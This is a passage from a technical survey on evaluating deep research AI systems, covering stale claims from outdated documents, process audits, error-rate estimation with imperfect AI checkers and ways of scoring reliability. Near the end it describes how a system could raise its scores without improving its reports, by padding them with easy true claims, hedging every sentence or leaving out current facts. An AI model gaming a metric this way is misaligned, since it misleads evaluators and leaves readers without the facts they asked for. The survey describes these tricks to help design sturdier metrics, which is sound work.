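where the sum runs over the questions in *E*, and the bracket counts 1 if the answer is now wrong and 0 if it is still right. Suppose a model knows 50 of the 87 medical answers and loses 15 of them after reading the documents. Its overturn rate is 30%. Dividing by all 87 questions would give 17%, and a model could then lower its rate simply by knowing less.

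In the mildest version of the test, the prompt contained a line such as "Retrieved documentation from 2019", followed by the old recommendation, with no instruction to trust the document. The old recommendation overturned 16 of 53 correct medical answers (30%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 19 of 51 (37%) for Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024. With samples this small, the true rates could be about 20% to 44% for Llama and 25% to 51% for Qwen. In the other three fields, the rates were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen.

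When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, each lost another 19 answers, which raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Some of that increase is the models doing as they were told, which a user who gives such an instruction should expect. But a company that builds the same instruction into its product may be causing stale claims without realising it.

GPT-5.5 knew more of the answers but still made errors when given outdated documents. Without a document, it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. A single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers and 12 of its 46 correct legal ones. These tests probably included the instruction to follow the document.

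In the medical tests with six open models, by contrast, current documents overturned no correct answers and fixed 97% to 100% of the wrong ones. The models followed almost any document they were given and had no way to tell which ones still applied.

Labelling a document "uncertain" did not help much either. In a separate prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave this label to 76 of the 87 outdated medical recommendations. Of the questions whose documents it labelled this way, it could answer 49 unaided, but it got 36 of those 49 wrong when told to follow the documents. A note of doubt in a system's log is therefore weak evidence that the system acted on that doubt.

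### Dates and validity

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. They took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. For each reversal, they gave every model the old document twice, dating the question once before the advice stopped applying and once after. The table gives the share of answers that used the old advice on the earlier date minus the share on the later date, in percentage points, so a perfect model would score 100.

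| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of 50 cases. It switched in all 50 when the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying.

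The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information. If a document is from 2019 and the question is from 2025, even a careful person couldn't tell from the dates alone whether the advice had changed in between. Stating when the advice stopped being valid makes the task much easier, because the model then only has to compare two dates. The experiment shows that large models can apply a validity interval when they have one. A research system would have to find that interval, for example by searching for whatever replaced a source before relying on it.

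### Why the newest page can be wrong

An obvious remedy is to prefer the newest page. Ahmed and colleagues tested a milder version, a program that ranks documents by relevance to the question and by year, with a small bonus for wording that shows a document replaces an earlier one. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the ranking lowered the overturn rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points (from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B on legal questions, for example), but all four rates stayed above 50%. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. With incorrect dates, the program never chose the current document.

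Correct dates are not enough, because a newer page may answer a slightly different question. In an example from Hu and colleagues, pages from before February 2024 list the sound engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied on four Grammy awards for Album of the Year. A page from 2026 lists Taylor Swift as having the most wins "among artists". Because that page covers only artists, it does not update the engineers' record. Another page dated 2026 might repeat the old tie.

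To measure the effect of such pages, Hu and colleagues built fixed collections for the same 144 questions, always including the correct pages. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

| Pages in the collection | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Correct pages only | 70.8% |
| Correct and outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Correct, outdated and wrong-scope pages | 55.6% |
| The same mix, plus republished and fabricated pages | 43.1% |
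| The same pages with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The four mixed collections contained roughly equal numbers of misleading pages, so the drop comes mainly from the type of misleading page. Choosing the newest page would work well in the second row but often fail in the rows below it. The last two rows are probably harsher than the ordinary web. The researchers created the republished and fabricated pages themselves and gave them addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which is a strong hint when the model can see the address.

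Ranking the pages by relevance and date before answering made GPT-5.4-mini slightly worse in all four mixed collections. Another method had a model first judge whether each page was relevant and reliable and met the question's requirements. This raised the score from 43.1% to 57.6% against republished and fabricated pages, but lowered it from 55.6% to 52.8% in the collection with only outdated and wrong-scope pages.

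Models already favour recent dates without being told to. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) added artificial dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. The dates alone moved some passages by as many as 95 places. When models compared two equally relevant passages, the dates reversed up to 25% of their preferences on average. An old article republished under a new date could therefore rank higher, even if nobody intended to deceive.

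*When Old Facts Return* (2026), a study of stored facts that change and change back, warns that sorting by the newest entry can rank less relevant ones too highly, and that a model told to favour recent statements can still pick the wrong value. It adds that its tests cover particular implementations, so other ways of using dates might do better. A sounder rule for a research system is to discard pages about a different question first, then compare the times that the remaining passages describe, using the date shown on a page only as a clue to those times.

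### From short answers to whole reports

Hu and colleagues had models give only a final answer, while Ahmed and colleagues had them write two or three sentences or choose between two options. Such short answers make reruns easy to compare, but neither study can show how often each cause produces a stale claim in a long report, where the model decides which facts to mention and may write dozens of claims that nobody asked for individually.

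Long reports also leave room for errors that are unlikely in short answers. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses a separate list of error types for long reports. One is "synthesis hallucination", in which the system fills a gap in its evidence with text that the sources barely support.

An evaluator can still apply TREKTRACE's method to a single claim from a report. The stale sentence about Chriss becomes the question "Who is PayPal's CEO?", asked as of the report date. The evidence that showed the claim to be stale is the gold page, and the other pages come from the log. This test shows whether those pages can mislead the model when it has only one question to answer. The model may have been handling hundreds of pages at once when it wrote the report, so it could pass this test and still have been misled then. Rerunning the whole report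 would be more realistic, but the new version might not mention the CEO at all.

### Auditing the whole research process

Zhan and colleagues audit the research process with a test called DeepHalluBench. They use the activity shown on the product's web page to reconstruct each run as rounds of planning, searching and summarising. AI judges then check the claims against the retrieved pages, and the planned actions against the user's request and the earlier findings. The audit measures all the failures that they count as hallucination: fabricated claims, misattributed claims, relevant evidence that the system neglected, user requirements it never addressed, actions that departed from the request, and actions based on earlier unsupported claims.

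The neglect score groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance, with 1 as the most relevant. Each group that the system ignored receives a penalty:

Penalty = passages in the group × lower-ranked groups the system used / rank of the group

Zhan and colleagues add up the penalties and divide by an estimate of the worst possible total. A system that ignored only the most relevant group would score 1, and one that ignored only the least relevant group would score 0.

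| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (0–1) | Neglected requirements | Misdirected actions | Actions based on earlier errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
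| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

No system did best on every measure. Salesforce's system neglected the least evidence, plausibly because it retrieved less, but it missed the most requirements. Grok's web page does not show its plans, so the last three measures are unavailable for it.

These rates are not typical of ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other research agents had hallucinated heavily on them, and made the other 25 impossible to answer. The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. Two people annotated 20 runs with a kappa of 0.83, and the researchers used the results to refine the judges over three rounds. The share of units with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 4%, but this was apparently measured on the same 20 runs, so the share could be higher on new ones.

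Zhan and colleagues found two tendencies that could make stale claims more likely. The systems relied disproportionately on what they found early, and used much less of the later material even when it was more relevant. They also favored information that appeared many times. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. News of a change may at first appear on only a page or two while the old fact is repeated on hundreds, so a system with these tendencies could easily miss it. DeepHalluBench does not count stale claims, so this explanation is plausible but has not been measured.

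To test whether the model was the cause, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system and kept everything else the same. On 20 tasks, the share of the system's evidence use that occurred in the early stage barely changed (38.9% and 39.4%). Its preference for repeated information also barely changed. This suggests that the way the system organises its research is part of the cause, although both models come from the same company.

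Zhan and colleagues also traced errors back to earlier ones. In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the process. Early errors have more later steps to affect, so some of this pattern would appear even if errors were spread evenly. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed searches by other systems and placed 45.9% of the decisive errors in the final third.

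Finding the decisive error from a log alone is difficult. Liang and colleagues gave AI auditors the question, the wrong answer and the full log, but not the correct answer or web access. Their best auditor, which used GPT-5.5, found the decisive step to within a small margin in 58.7% of cases. It also identified the cause and proposed an adequate repair in only 32.3% of cases.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts mark the harmful steps in 2,790 runs. They found such steps in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer, so a correct answer does not mean the process was sound. Search steps were less often harmful than steps that made decisions or wrote the final answer, which fits the results from TREKTRACE. On 1,000 of these runs, the best AI auditor identified the first harmful step only 24.1% of the time. TREKTRACE's task is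 easier because it is given the correct answer and can test each explanation by running the model again.

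## Estimating error rates from samples and imperfect checkers

A developer who knows what caused one error still has to find out how common such errors are. Few evaluators can check every claim, so they usually estimate the error rate from a sample. Both human and AI checkers make mistakes, so the estimate usually relies on some wrong verdicts.

### Choosing which claims to check

To estimate an error rate, the evaluator can list all the claims in the reports and pick some at random. If *p* is the share of errors in a random sample of *n* claims, the 95% margin of error is approximately

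Margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 10 errors in 100 claims, the margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4% and 16%. Checking 400 claims would halve the margin.

A random sample is an inefficient way to find errors, because most claims in it are correct. An evaluator who wants errors to fix should pick claims that look doubtful, but the share of errors among those will overstate the error rate for the reports as a whole. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* says that chatbots made dozens of major errors in an earlier trial where they had to assess false claims, but that number does not measure how often they are wrong about ordinary questions.

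Reweighting can turn a sample that over-represents doubtful claims into an estimate for all claims, if the evaluator knows each claim's chance of selection. Suppose an AI checker marks 200 of 1,000 claims as doubtful. The evaluator examines 60 of these and finds 30 wrong, then examines 40 of the other 800 and finds 2 wrong. The error rate in the sample is 32%. But each doubtful claim in the sample represents 200/60 = 3.33 claims, and each of the others represents 800/40 = 20. The estimated number of errors is therefore 30 × 3.33 + 2 × 20 = 140, or 14% of all claims. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Its weakness is that it can depend heavily on a few claims. One more error among the 40 would have raised the estimate to 16%.

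*DeepFact*'s figure of 27% unsupported claims came from a sample of this kind. The paper oversampled claims that an AI checker had flagged, and also favoured claims central to a report's argument. It does not give the size of the extra weight for flagged claims, so readers cannot convert the 27% into a rate for whole reports. In its example allocation, claims rated irrelevant had no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. An evaluator who wants both a rate and a list of errors can divide the budget between a random sample and a sample of doubtful claims, and calculate the rate from the random sample alone.

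### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong claims that it flags as wrong. Its *specificity* is the share of correct claims that it passes. Let *p* now be the true error rate and *q* the share of claims that the checker flags. The flags consist of wrong claims that the checker caught and correct claims that it flagged by mistake:

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

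Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the formula for a failure rate, as this section does. Many papers on AI judges instead estimate the share of correct answers, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.

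Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of claims. The corrected error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%. In a set of 1,600 claims, 140 would be wrong and 1,460 correct. The checker would flag 119 of the wrong claims and 73 of the correct ones, so 38% of its 192 flags would be false alarms.

False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. If only 5% of 2,000 claims are wrong, the same checker catches 85 of the 100 errors but also flags 95 of the 1,900 correct claims, so more than half of its flags are false. For this checker, the raw rate overstates the error rate whenever fewer than 25% of claims are wrong. Above that point, missed errors outnumber false alarms and the raw rate is too low.

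The correction can be drastic for existing checkers. DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1 accepted 88.2% of the supported claims in its benchmark and, judging by its other published scores, rejected about three-quarters of the unsupported ones. If it performed the same way on ordinary reports and flagged 12% of their claims, the corrected error rate would be close to zero, because false alarms would account for nearly all the flags. It probably accepts a larger share of supported claims in ordinary reports, since the benchmark over-represents claims that another checker had rejected, but an evaluator would have to measure that share to be sure.

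### Where to spend human labels

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set, which contains claims that both people and the checker have judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examines AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With only 70 similar pairs, the true sensitivity could be between about 0.77 and 0.93.

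Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the margin of error. Let *n* be the number of claims the checker judged, and let *w* and *c* be the numbers of wrong and correct claims in the calibration set. With *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the margin is approximately

Margin = 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*c* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*w*) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

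They recommend a slightly adjusted version for small samples. In their simulations, with a judge much worse than the one above, the adjusted 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, the formula shows that human labels can be more valuable than AI verdicts. Each row of this table uses 200 human labels, and the true error rate is 8.75%.

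| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| AI verdicts on 1,000 claims, corrected with 100 wrong and 100 correct claims | ±5.5 |
| AI verdicts on 1,000 claims, corrected with 38 wrong and 162 correct claims | ±4.7 |
| Human labels on 200 random claims, no AI | ±3.9 |
| Human labels on 200 random claims, adjusted with AI verdicts on those and 1,000 others | ±3.0 |

The second row follows Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the calibration set. Most of the labels should go to correct claims here because most claims in the reports are correct, so a small mistake in the estimated specificity has a large effect on the estimated error rate. But the evaluator would have to label more than 400 randomly chosen claims to find 38 wrong ones, unless they plant errors that resemble natural ones.

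The third row has a smaller margin without any AI verdicts, and even an unlimited number of them would only reduce the second row's margin to 4.0 points. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven AI judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another test.

The last row uses a method known as PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human error rate and adjusts it if the labelled sample looks unusual to the AI checker:

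Estimate = human error rate in the sample + *λ* × (AI flag rate in the other claims − AI flag rate in the sample)

The weight *λ* is larger when the checker agrees more closely with people, and is about 0.5 in this example. If people find errors in 8% of the sample, and the checker flags 11% of the sample and 12% of the other claims, the estimate is 8% + 0.5 × (12% − 11%), or 8.5%. If the checker is useless, *λ* falls to zero and the estimate is the 8% that people found. For an evaluator who can collect a couple of hundred human labels, this method seems a better default than correcting AI verdicts with Rogan and Gladen's formula.

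All four methods assume the human labels are correct. The specialists in *DeepFact* missed many planted errors when they worked alone, so labels of that quality could make any of these estimates badly wrong. If people and the AI checker overlook the same errors, the checker's sensitivity will look higher than it is.

### Reusing a calibration

An evaluator may want to calibrate a checker once and use the result for several systems. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the systems have different error rates, provided the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If either changes, the corrected rates can be wrong. Suppose two systems both have a true error rate of 8.75%, but the checker's specificity is 0.95 on system A's reports and 0.90 on system B's, perhaps because B cites sources that are harder to find. The checker flags 12% of A's claims and 16.6% of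 B's. Correcting both with A's calibration gives 8.75% for A and 14.5% for B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this with real answers. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The AI judge Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction moved the estimate further from the true difference, and the interval wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma.

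Calibrating the judge separately for each model brought the estimate to within about 5 points of the true difference, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points. The underlying problem was that the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 on Gemma's answers. When the sum is exactly 1, a judge flags correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the error rate. Fiedler advises evaluators to publish this sum for each system, with its uncertainty, and to make weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems.

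The same problem can arise within a single system's reports. If a checker relies partly on what it learned in training, a calibration set of mostly stable facts will probably overstate its sensitivity to stale claims.

### Mistaking stale claims for false ones

A checker that finds that Enrique Lores runs PayPal can mark "Alex Chriss is CEO" as wrong without checking whether Chriss ever held the job. If it then labels the claim "never true", it has detected the error but misclassified it. The table shows how such a checker might label 1,000 claims.

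| Checker's label | Correct claims | Never-true claims | Stale claims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 890 | 4 | 6 | 900 |
| Never true | 10 | 36 | 24 | 70 |
| Stale | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Actual number | 900 | 40 | 60 | 1,000 |

The checker reports 100 errors, which is the correct total because its 10 false alarms happen to offset its 10 misses. But it classifies 70 as never true and 30 as stale, when the actual counts are 40 and 60. A developer would conclude that the system's errors are mostly invented claims, when most are out of date.

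Lee and colleagues extend the correction to several labels. The evaluator measures how often the checker gives each label to each kind of claim, then calculates which true counts would produce the observed totals. Here, the checker labels half of all stale claims as stale and never uses that label for anything else, so 30 stale labels imply 60 stale claims. About 24 of those 60 will be among the 70 claims labelled "never true". The other 46 are 90% of the claims that were never true and about 1.1% of the correct ones, which gives 40 never-true claims and 900 correct ones.

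However, the calibration set needs enough claims of every kind. In 200 random claims from these reports, only about 12 would be stale. If the checker recognised 6 of them, its true recognition rate could be from about 25% to 75%. If it then labelled 30 claims stale in the reports, the actual number could be between 40 and 118. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, with six grades for scientific papers, the correction brought four of the six estimates clearly closer to the truth and left the other two about as far off as before. The corrected estimates also varied two to five times as much between repetitions as the uncorrected ones. Evaluators who care about stale claims should therefore add more of them to the calibration set, using facts with known dates of change.

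A single accuracy figure cannot replace the table. Ahmed and colleagues used an AI judge to label answers as timely, superseded or unclear, and it matched the final human labels on 92.5% of 200 answers. Its 15 mistakes would have little effect on the stale rate if they were spread evenly, but a large effect if most were superseded answers that the judge labelled as something else. People also found the task hard, as the two annotators initially agreed on only 76% of the answers and a third person settled the other 48.

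### Claims from the same report

The margins so far assume that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. Claims in one report often depend on the same pages, so a single outdated page can make several of them stale. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the verdicts within a report are. It is 0 if two claims from the same report are no more alike than two from different reports, and 1 if every claim in a report has the same verdict. With *m* claims from each report, the variance of the estimated error rate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

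Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Suppose an evaluator checks 50 claims in each of 20 reports and finds an error rate of 10%. If the 1,000 claims were independent, the margin of error would be 1.9 points. With a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the margin grows by a factor of √5.9, to 4.5 points. The 1,000 claims give about as much information as 170 independent ones.

Checking more claims in the same reports would hardly reduce the margin. Even with an unlimited number of claims from those 20 reports, it would be about 4.2 points. Taking 10 claims from each of 100 reports would reduce it to 2.6 points with the same number of checks, but the evaluator would have to generate 80 more reports.

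Clustering also widens the margin of error on the corrected rate. If the 1,000 claims behind the earlier estimate of 8.75% came from 20 reports with this correlation, and the calibration set had 100 wrong and 100 correct claims, the margin would grow from 5.5 to 7.9 points. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers margins of error for language model tests, but Lee and colleagues point out that such methods assume correct verdicts. An evaluator who uses an AI checker has to allow for uncertainty from both the sample and the checker.

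Resampling whole reports avoids having to estimate *ρ*. *DeepFact* used this method to compare checkers on its 15 test reports. A program drew 15 reports at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between two checkers' scores. It did this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed the interval. DeepFact-Eval's lead over SmolAgents was 15.0 points, with an interval of 9.5 to 20.5. Each draw used the same reports for both checkers, so a difficult report lowered both scores and had little effect on the difference. With so few reports, such intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow.

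*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled 82 papers in the same way and also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. Its intervals therefore include uncertainty from both the choice of papers and the limited calibration set. An evaluator of research reports could do the same with reports.

### Running the system again

A deep research system can write very different reports from the same prompt. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial system an identical prompt ten times. For a typical pair of reports, about 12% of the organisations, AI models and other entities named in either appeared in both. For cited web addresses, the figure was just over 1%. Two such reports could still be equally accurate, but checking one provides little evidence about the particular claims in the other.

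Some of this variation comes from the search and some from the model. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find and organise research papers, ran every model three times. Scores varied very little when the models received fixed input and more when they had to search, although the broad ranking stayed the same. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found considerable variation even when agents analysed the same data. For three of the models, two runs reached different conclusions in 12% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. A fourth, Qwen3-32B, was much less consistent.

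Measuring how much a system's error rate changes from run to run requires generating new reports, not just rechecking the same ones. *TVIR* (2026), a test of reports that combine text and images, evaluated all its results three times and found little variation. It concludes that random variation is unlikely to explain the differences between systems. But repeated evaluation mainly shows that the judge is consistent, and a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

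To estimate an average error rate, adding new questions usually helps more than repeating the same ones. Suppose error rates have a standard deviation of 6 points between questions and 4 points between runs of the same question. With 60 reports, running 20 questions three times each gives a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points, while running 60 questions once each gives 1.8. It is still worth repeating a few questions to measure how much reports on the same question vary.

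For its benchmark, Full Fact has asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand. One of the benchmark's five criteria is consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. The first report found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but sometimes presented outdated information as current, and that one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A user who asked only once could have seen either a good answer or a bad one.

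Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions would come to 1,540 answers per chatbot. Because they cover only 22 questions, they would measure the stability of a chatbot's answers much better than its general error rate. Answers can change from day to day because of the model's random choices, different search results or changes in the facts themselves. Asking each question several times on the same day would help isolate the random variation. Consistent answers can also be out of date. For example, a benefit might rise in April while a chatbot keeps giving the March figure all summer.

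## Combining error counts into a reliability score

Anyone comparing deep research systems will want to combine the verdicts into one score. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, and a checker finds that 150 are supported, 8 were never true, 12 are stale and 30 are unverifiable. Even if every verdict is right, there are at least four defensible scores for these counts.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
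| --- | --- | --- |
| Only supported claims count as successes | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| Unverifiable claims are left out | 150 / 170 | 88.2% |
| Only contradicted claims (never true or stale) count as failures | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Only never-true claims count as failures | 192 / 200 | 96% |

### The unverifiable claims

The 75% score counts all 30 unverifiable claims as wrong, and the 90% score counts them all as right, so the real share of correct claims must lie between the two. The 88.2% score is accurate only if the unverifiable claims are right as often as the ones the checker could settle. It may be too high, because invented claims are especially likely to be unverifiable. If a report cites a clinical trial that never took place, for example, there is unlikely to be a published source that contradicts it. Without more evidence about these claims, it is safest to publish the range of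 75% to 90%.

The first rule can give very low scores when the checker has little evidence. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved pages supported it. Biographies by six models scored between 6% and 14%, but the largest group of claims was neither supported nor contradicted. Those scores reflect the match between the claims and the retrieved pages more than how many claims were false.

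The 96% score is useful to a developer who wants to know how often a system states things that were never true. But it would be misleading to call it a reliability score, because the reader still receives 12 out-of-date statements.

### Claims, pages and reports

The 200-claim report has errors in 20 of its claims, or 10%. If it is 20 pages long, it has one error per page. A 5-page report on the same question might have 40 claims and 6 errors, which is 15% of its claims and 1.2 errors per page. The long report does better on both measures, but its reader has 20 errors to find instead of 6. Errors per page is the weakest of these measures, because a system can lower it by writing more prose around the same claims.

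A chart by OpenAI, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that the unit can change a ranking.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The model o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o when scored per claim and slightly worse when scored per response. One likely reason is that o3 makes about one more claim per response, which gives it more chances to include a major error. The last column helps identify models that avoid errors by making few claims. For example, gpt-5-main has a lower error rate than o3 but also makes 1.8 fewer correct claims per response.

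Repetition can also raise a score. If 40 of the 150 supported claims appear again in the report's summary and the evaluator counts every mention, the score rises from 75% to 79% (190 of 240). Counting each claim only once prevents this. An error in the summary may still deserve extra weight, because some people will read only the summary.

### How much each error counts

A wrong founding year and a wrong dose each count as one error, but few readers would consider them equally bad. Suppose 18 of the 20 errors are minor and 2 would change the report's recommendation. If evaluators deduct 1 point for a minor error and 10 for a serious one, the report loses 38 of 200 points and scores 81%. A report with 30 minor errors would score 85%, even though it has 10 more errors. Evaluators should set the weights before they see any results, because it is easy to find weights that favour a preferred system.

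Another approach is to cap the score of any report with a serious fault. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a comparison of six systems that write medical research papers, capped a system's total score if its citations fell below a threshold. Four of the six systems hit the cap. The cap stops good writing from offsetting invented references, but it also hides any differences among those four systems.

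Stale claims need a weight too. Let *F* be the number of claims that were never true, *S* the number of stale claims, *N* the number of all claims, and *w* the weight of a stale claim relative to one that was never true. Then

Score = 1 − (*F* + *w* × *S*) / *N*

For the 200-claim report, the score is 90% when *w* is 1, 93% when it is 0.5 and 96% when it is 0.

A weight below 1 can be reasonable for stale claims because old information is often close to the truth. If a trading fee was 0.5% last month and is now 0.3%, the old figure may still be good enough for a rough comparison. But stale claims are harder for readers to catch, because the cited page may be genuine and agree with the claim, so a weight above 1 is also reasonable for some uses. One practical way to choose *w* is to compare repair times. If an editor needs 5 minutes to update a stale figure and 20 minutes to rewrite an argument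 that rests on a false one, *w* is 0.25.

### Credit for admitting uncertainty

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy alone, so a model that guesses can rank above one that gives no answer when it is uncertain. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time, compared with 1% for o4-mini. In an accuracy score, each of those non-answers counts the same as a wrong answer.

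A simple remedy is to give 1 point for a correct claim, nothing for leaving the matter open, and −*k* points for a wrong claim. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, making the claim earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. That is positive only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

When the penalty *k* is 1, a system gains on average by making any claim that is more likely right than wrong, but when *k* is 9, the claim should be more than 90% likely to be right. A larger *k* therefore calls for more caution, so it suits a medical report better than a list of restaurants.

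A system could exploit this rule by adding "may" to every sentence. "Alex Chriss may be PayPal's CEO" is hard to mark as false, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know who the CEO is. The evaluator can reserve credit for statements that identify what is missing, such as "PayPal has not given a starting date for its new chief financial officer". The evaluator can also compare the claims a report marks as uncertain with those it states plainly. If 90% of both groups are true, the hedges don't help readers identify which claims are less reliable.

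### Raising the score without improving the report

*Core* (2024) describes two tricks that raise the share of supported claims. A model can add vague or trivially true statements, or repeat and paraphrase the facts it is most likely to have right. A deep research system can also avoid current facts. Suppose 60 of the report's 200 claims concern current facts that changed recently, and 40 of these are supported, 12 stale and 8 unverifiable. The next table shows what happens if the system adds 100 easy true claims to the report, or leaves out the 60 claims about current facts.

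| Version of the report | Supported, out of all | Unverifiable left out | Only contradicted claims fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 75.0% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| With 100 easy claims added | 83.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Without the 60 current claims | 78.6% | 93.2% | 94.3% |

Both changes raise all three scores. The padded report still has all 20 errors. The evasive report has only 8 errors, but it also lacks 40 correct facts about the present, which may be why the reader ordered it.

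Measures of coverage address the second problem. Jafari and colleagues have a language model extract a list of relevant facts from retrieved pages, then check how many of them appear in the response. They call this share recall, and they call the share of the response's claims that the evidence supports precision. In a second version of recall, an AI judge rates how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic. These ratings give each fact an importance:

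Weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of all the facts on the list

Suppose a list has 3 recent changes with an importance of 1 each and 7 background facts with an importance of 0.5 each. A report that includes all the background facts but none of the recent changes has a recall of 70% but a weighted recall of 3.5 out of 6.5, or 54%.

Jafari and colleagues combine precision *P* and recall *R* into the F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either of them is low. Suppose an expert lists 40 facts that the 200-claim report should contain, 20 of them current. The original report states 30 of the 40 correctly, including 14 current ones. If precision leaves out the unverifiable claims, its F1 score is 81%. Without the current claims, the report covers only 16 of the 40 facts, and its F1 score falls to 56%. But the padded report's score rises to 83%,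 because padding improves precision without reducing recall. Coverage measures therefore discourage evasion but not padding. To discourage padding, the evaluator needs to count only claims that are informative and unique, as in *Core*.

The list of required facts must be correct as of the report date, and an out-of-date value must not count as coverage. Longer reports can also score higher on coverage simply because they make more claims. On one set of questions, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall of the six models (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini made about a third fewer claims, yet its recall was almost as high (42.6%) and its precision was much higher (38.6%).

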